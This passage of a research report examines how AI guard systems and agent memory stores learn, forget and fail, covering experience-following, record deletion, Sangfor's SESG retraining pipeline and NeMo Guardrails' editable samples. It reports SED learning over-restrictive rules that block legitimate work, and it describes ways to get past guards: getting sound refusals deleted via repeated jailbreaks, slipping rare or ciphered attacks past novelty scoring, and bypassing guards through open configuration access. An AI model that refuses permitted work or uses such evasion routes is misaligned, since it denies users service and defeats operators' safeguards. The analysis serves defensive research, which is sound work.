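- A driving agent planned a vehicle's path in 2,000 situations. It started with 180 records and retrieved one each time.
- A network agent identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. It started with 100 records and retrieved three each time.

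The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output in that record. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also saw it in the driving agent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Experience-following helps when the record is right, but the agent also tends to repeat a record's errors. If the agent then saves the new run, later tasks can retrieve the error from either record.

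To measure this effect, the researchers ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved situations but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. From the start, the agent did better with the corrected records. The gap widened over time when the agent had saved every run, or every run that a model approved.

The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly under four rules for saving records. For the strictest rule, the researchers simulated human review by comparing each output with the known answer.

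| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed the check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they saved every interaction than when they saved none, though the difference was tiny for the network agent. Torres and colleagues observe that agents with long-term memory nonetheless tend to save everything.

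Letting a model approve new records gave mixed results. The health-records agent saved about 1,780 records this way but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records were wrong. It still did much better than with its starting records alone, while the driving agent did worse.

#### Deleting old records

Xiong and colleagues then tested three ways of deleting records:

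- Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has seldom used. For the health-records agent, these were records it had not retrieved once in the last 200 tasks.
- History-based deletion removes records that lead to poor results. The agent must have retrieved a record at least five times, and the average result of those tasks must fall below a threshold.
- Combined deletion uses both tests. The paper's formula removes only records that fail both, but the resulting stores were smaller than with either test alone, so the system probably removed records that failed either one.

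In the next table, "checked" means the known answers determined which runs to save and how well each record had worked. "Judged" means a model made both decisions.

| Deletion rule | Health: checked | Health: judged | Driving: checked | Driving: judged | Network: checked | Network: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 31.4% | 50.9% | 37.0% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Periodic | 39.0% | 30.3% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 61.8% | 59.6% |
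| History-based | 42.7% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 34.0% | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Combined | 42.9% | 29.5% | 49.8% | 35.6% | 63.5% | 53.8% |

History-based deletion helped all three agents when it used known answers, but it lowered the network agent's score by 7.6 points when it used a model's judgments, because the model sometimes removed useful records. A deployed defense has no answer key, so the "judged" columns better indicate what its operator could expect.

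Periodic deletion saved the most space relative to its effect on accuracy. With known answers, it cut the health-records agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. But in a defensive store, it would remove entries for rare attacks, even dangerous ones. If an attack arrives once in 1,000 requests and nothing else retrieves its entry, the entry has an 82% chance of going unused for 200 requests.

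History-based deletion could remove the pharmacy's old refusals if the judge applies the new policy. But an attacker might use the same rule to remove sound entries. If a new jailbreak succeeds five times while the search returns the same sound refusal, that refusal's average result falls and the system may delete it, even though it is still useful against other attacks.

The researchers also tested a change in the kind of task. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and ran the groups one after another. Performance mostly stayed close to that of a run without the shift. The correct answer to each task stayed the same throughout, so this test resembles attackers moving on to new methods more than a policy change.

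### Learning from harmless work

SED also relies on a model's judgment to decide what to learn. When its judge wrongly flagged harmless AgentHarm tasks, SED learned rules that blocked similar legitimate work. The agent scored 63.1% when SED kept learning from the harmless tasks, compared with 64.7% when the store was frozen.

The 1.6-point difference is small, and learning may not explain all of it. The 63.1% is also SED's score in the main results, where each benchmark began with an empty store, so the two stores may have started with different rules.

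The direction of the change is still a concern for longer runs, because SED has no good way to detect a rule that blocks too much. It discards refused runs, so it keeps no record when a bad rule makes the agent refuse legitimate work. None of its organizer's four operations simply retires a rule. Le and colleagues acknowledge that an evolving memory could accumulate overly restrictive rules. Membrane is better able to correct itself, because it also learns from harmless requests that the guard refused and can delete a cell.

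### Sangfor's guard in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, sells. The company uses a system called SESG to retrain the guard, a classifier with 1.7 billion weights, each time a new threat gets past it. The guard's record shows how fast an operator can find and close a gap in live use, but not how reliable an example store would be, because the guard does not retrieve examples.

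A typical update takes about 16 hours. Sangfor's security team spends about two hours confirming the threat and collecting evidence. Language models then generate about 4,000 training samples in five hours, the system takes three hours to check and select samples, and retraining takes six. Two of the six updates in the study took about 24 hours because they needed an extra round of training.

The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Ming and colleagues say that SESG needs roughly a fifth of the manual time, but the ratio between the midpoints of the two ranges, 20 and 65 hours, is a little under a third. These hours also exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat. With an example store, defenders could skip the six hours of retraining, but someone would still have to discover and confirm the attack.

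From April to June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and SESG closed 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that wrote the samples were weak in that language, and the security team took over after two failed attempts. Before SESG, the team could handle three or four new threats a month.

The older guard had become outdated. It caught only 42.6% of harmful requests related to gambling, which its training had not covered. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the updates for these threats, the guard caught 98.9% of harmful gambling requests and 97.7% of harmful role-play requests, and it blocked fewer than 2% of harmless requests in each category.

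SESG also checks that a new version still handles old threats. It releases a version only if F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) reaches 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. The operator of an example store could run a similar test after adding or deleting entries.

To retain what it learned earlier, SESG retrains on the samples it selected for every past threat. If Sangfor reversed a policy, every update would reinforce the old policy until someone removed the samples based on it.

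#### The novelty score

SESG looks for new kinds of harmful content by measuring how far each conversation lies from the guard's training data. For a conversation x, the score is

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten training samples nearest to x, and the cosine compares embeddings. If all ten have a similarity of 0.9 to the conversation, it scores 0.1. If they all have a similarity of 0.6, it scores 0.4 and is more novel.

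The system scores each training sample against the others and sets the cutoff at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of traffic that resembles the training data will therefore exceed the cutoff even when nothing new is happening. The system reduces this noise by grouping the flagged conversations and sending the security team only groups of at least 30. The team then decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

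With a threshold of 30 cases, the system misses rare attacks. Suppose a service handles 50,000 conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains a new attack. Collecting 30 cases would take 60 days, even if every case exceeded the cutoff and the system put them all in the same group. An attacker who needs only a few successes could finish long before then.

The score can also miss an old topic in a new disguise. In the arrow model with a long topic arrow, the explosives request in a cipher had a similarity of 0.80 to the stored role-play. If all ten nearest samples were that close, the request would score only 0.20. Sangfor uses the score only to find new harmful topics. Its team finds new jailbreaks through customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of them unreliable. They write that even for new topics,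 the team learns of most gaps through customers.

AdaptiveGuard, another system in the study, retrains only when an automatic detector flags requests as unusual. The detector did not distinguish two kinds of misinformation from ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them. Its F1 was 18.8% on one and 70.1% on the other, while SESG reached about 99% on both.

Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation at the start of each update to keep the evidence clean and make the process hard to poison. Membrane and SED can learn without that step. At Sangfor it takes about two hours per threat, a modest delay unless an attack is spreading very quickly.

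### Who can edit the examples in deployed tools

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding checks to chatbots, retrieves examples. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, it searches a set of sample user messages, puts the five best matches in a prompt and asks a model to label what the user wants. One sample pairs a question about the monthly unemployment rate with the label "ask about headline numbers". The model's label can trigger a response the developer has defined. Similar searches retrieve sample conversation patterns and sample replies.

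These samples help sort requests and are not necessarily past attacks. A developer could add attack samples with a label that triggers a refusal, and the library would then work much like the stores described earlier. A bad sample could then cause the system to refuse a harmless question. But the model can also choose a label outside the predefined list, as NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* points out, so a sample does not fully determine the result.

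Ordinary users have no built-in way to add samples. According to NVIDIA's *Run the Guardrails Server*, the server loads its configuration from a local folder when it starts, and NVIDIA advises against automatic reloading outside development. Therefore, only people who can edit the files and restart the server can change the samples. This makes it much harder for a user to poison the samples than in SED, but an outdated sample stays until someone edits the files.

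Who can edit the samples also depends on where the library runs. In a guide to OpenShift, its platform for running software on clusters of machines, Red Hat (2026) has developers upload the configuration to the cluster as a ConfigMap, an object that holds settings. Anyone with permission to change that object could change the samples. Red Hat's example defines no conversation patterns and leaves the file for them empty.

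NVIDIA's NeMo Platform is a separate product. Its *Configuration Structure* describes a fixed sample conversation that the software adds to every prompt without a search. A bad edit to that conversation would affect all requests, whereas a bad entry in a store affects only the requests that retrieve it.

The default settings also let more people make such an edit. NVIDIA's *Manage Configurations* documents an interface through which software can create, change and delete guard configurations. Access checks are off by default, and NVIDIA's *Authentication and Authorization* states that the platform then allows all requests. Even with the checks on, every user who logs in can edit resources in the default workspace, according to NVIDIA's *Roles and Permissions*. NVIDIA presents the open setting as a way to get started and tells operators to turn the checks on for production. An intruder with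 this access could bypass all the guards with one setting in the configuration, without needing a poisoned example.

### Incidents in real products

Misleading a deployed agent does not necessarily involve poisoning its memory, and poisoning a personal assistant's memory differs from poisoning a defensive store. Torres and colleagues cite recent incidents with Meta's customer-support agents as evidence that false information can manipulate deployed agents. They see a further danger in agents storing such information in long-term memory, which they tested in a laboratory. The poisoning results for Membrane and SED also come from researchers' trials, not from attacks on a live service.

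A poisoned defensive store might be hard to recognize in a live service. In the trials, the main symptom was an increase in refusals, but a stale entry, a false alarm or a new model that refuses more often could equally cause one. To tell these apart, an operator needs a log of the entries included in the prompt for each refused request. They can then repeat the request without a suspect entry and, if the refusal disappears, check when the entry was added and who or what wrote it.
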